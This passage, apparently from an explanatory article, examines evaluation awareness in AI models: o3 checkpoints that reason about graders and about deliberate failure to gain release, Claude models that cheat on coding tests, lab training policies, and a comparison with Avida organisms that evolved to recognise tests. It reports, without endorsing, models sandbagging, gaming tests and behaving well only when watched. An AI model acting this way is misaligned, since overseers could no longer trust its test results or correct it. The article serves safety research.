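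Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because on the test with the falsified log, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same. The checkpoints also searched for the program that would grade them, and used odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking.

One comparison suggests that this was more than a verbal habit. In one version, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. In the second, they told it that a low score would block its release. Failing on purpose would help the model get released only in the first version. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training in the first version but not in the second.

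More metagaming did not make the model better behaved, however. Its rate of misaligned actions in the alignment tests generally stayed high or increased.

Alignment training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. On the test that rewarded deliberate failure, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. On the log test, metagaming nearly vanished and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. That could be a real improvement, or the model could have learned to stop writing such thoughts down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these two possibilities apart.

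### Three possible causes

Evaluation awareness could come from the text models are trained on, from reinforcement learning, or from how a laboratory chooses among finished models. Each cause should leave different evidence.

| Cause | What we should see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of tests in the training data | Models know about particular tests and testers | The o3 checkpoints used "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, for almost anything connected with testing |
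| Reinforcement learning | A rise within a single training run | The rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent in the o3 run |
| Selection among models | Chosen candidates are more aware than rejected ones made with the same recipe | Needs figures for rejected candidates |

The first two causes probably work together. Before reinforcement learning begins, a model has already trained on descriptions of graders and safety tests. If reasoning about what a grader will reward leads to higher scores, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit, even if the model has no hidden goal to protect. An experiment could check this by removing the descriptions of tests from the training data, repeating the same reinforcement learning run, and measuring whether awareness rises as much.

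Choosing between finished models can't explain the rise during the o3 run, which happened between two checkpoints of a single run. Such choices could partly explain the increases from one Claude model to the next, but there are other plausible explanations. Successive models are more capable and were trained on more text about testing, and their developers have changed the training methods.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of selection. It samples a huge number of attempts and makes the successful ones more likely, which is closer to evolution in a population than a company's choice between a few models is. But by the time the company chooses, reinforcement learning has already shaped every candidate.

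### What laboratories keep out of training

Anthropic kept prompts that resemble its honeypot tests out of the training data for Opus 4.5. It also does not train on the model's written reasoning, so a model that is aware of a test is more likely to mention it. OpenAI is similarly cautious about training against metagaming, because the model might learn to hide it. It is using the remarks that models still write down to develop other ways to detect metagaming.

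Those rules cover what goes into training, but not whether the test results influence which model a laboratory keeps. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.5 during training and, for dangerous capabilities, used the highest score any version achieved, which is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a risk. But its account of the release process includes no rule against choosing a version because it did well on alignment tests.

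Laboratories also use test results to decide what to change in the next model. Anthropic keeps a set of coding problems on which earlier Claude models often cheated, for instance by writing code to fit the tests. The cheating rate on these problems fell from 14 per cent for Opus 4.1 to 0 per cent for Opus 4.5. On a separate set of impossible tasks, where a model must either give up or cheat, the rate fell only from 80 to 55 per cent. The impossible tasks are a harder test, but a fall to zero on problems chosen because older models cheated on them is still weak evidence that the cheating has stopped elsewhere.

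OpenAI describes a more direct route, in which developers turn misbehaviour caught in ordinary use into a new test and then improve their models' scores on it. OpenAI warns that this could keep selecting for models that behave well only where they expect monitoring.

The tests are under selection too. Hobbhahn reports that building a test now includes a stage of convincing the model that it isn't being tested. In one test, OpenAI's o4-mini refused to believe in a successor it was told about, so Apollo had to rewrite the whole set-up until the model found it plausible. If testers revise a scenario until the model stops objecting, the result may be a more realistic test, or one that the model recognises as a test without saying so.

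### How closely laboratories resemble Avida

Ofria's organisms, which stopped replicating when given a test's inputs, are the clearest example of a population evolving to recognise a test. Conditions at AI laboratories differ in several ways.

| | Ofria's experiment in Avida | Successive AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | Many, in one continuous run | A few releases a year |
| Population | A grid full of organisms | A few candidates, sometimes dozens |
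| Inheritance | An almost exact copy of the program | Sometimes the weights, often only the data and recipe |
| Test | Fixed inputs at first, then random ones | Changes often, but models can read about old tests |
| Benefit of passing while behaving differently elsewhere | Large, since fast replicators took over the grid | Uncertain |

Selection among models involves so few generations and candidates that it is unlikely to create test recognition from nothing, but it could spread a tendency that already exists. Suppose candidates that recognise tests are twice as likely to be chosen, and their successors inherit the tendency. The odds that a chosen model has it then double with each generation. A tendency present in 1 per cent of candidates would take seven generations to reach 50 per cent, while one present in 20 per cent would take two. Training on text and reinforcement learning have already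 made test recognition fairly common, so having few generations offers less protection than it seems to.

If each new model inherited only the training recipe, this adaptation to the test would slow down, as it does with a lucky benchmark score. But evaluation awareness appeared under different recipes at two companies, so training a new model from scratch would probably not remove it.

Changing the tests often should work better with models than it did in the second version of the Avida test, where organisms passed by chance. A new scenario removes familiar cues such as names and file formats, but it still has the feature alignment tests share, an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave.

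The last row of the table is the most uncertain. In Avida, fast replication was an advantage everywhere except in the test. For AI models, the closest parallel is pressure to complete tasks. A model that cheats on hard coding problems may do better on capability tests and worse on alignment tests. If a laboratory selects for both scores, it could choose a model that cheats except when it recognises an alignment test. That model would beat one that never cheats only if cheating raised its capability scores, and laboratories also look for cheating in capability tests.

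Ofria solved the problem by measuring organisms in the main world, where his system tracked every line of descent. Laboratories can similarly monitor models in ordinary use, but they can't record everything the models do. OpenAI gives the example of a model working where privacy rules limit what anyone may store. Such a model could correctly infer that its actions are less likely to be reviewed.
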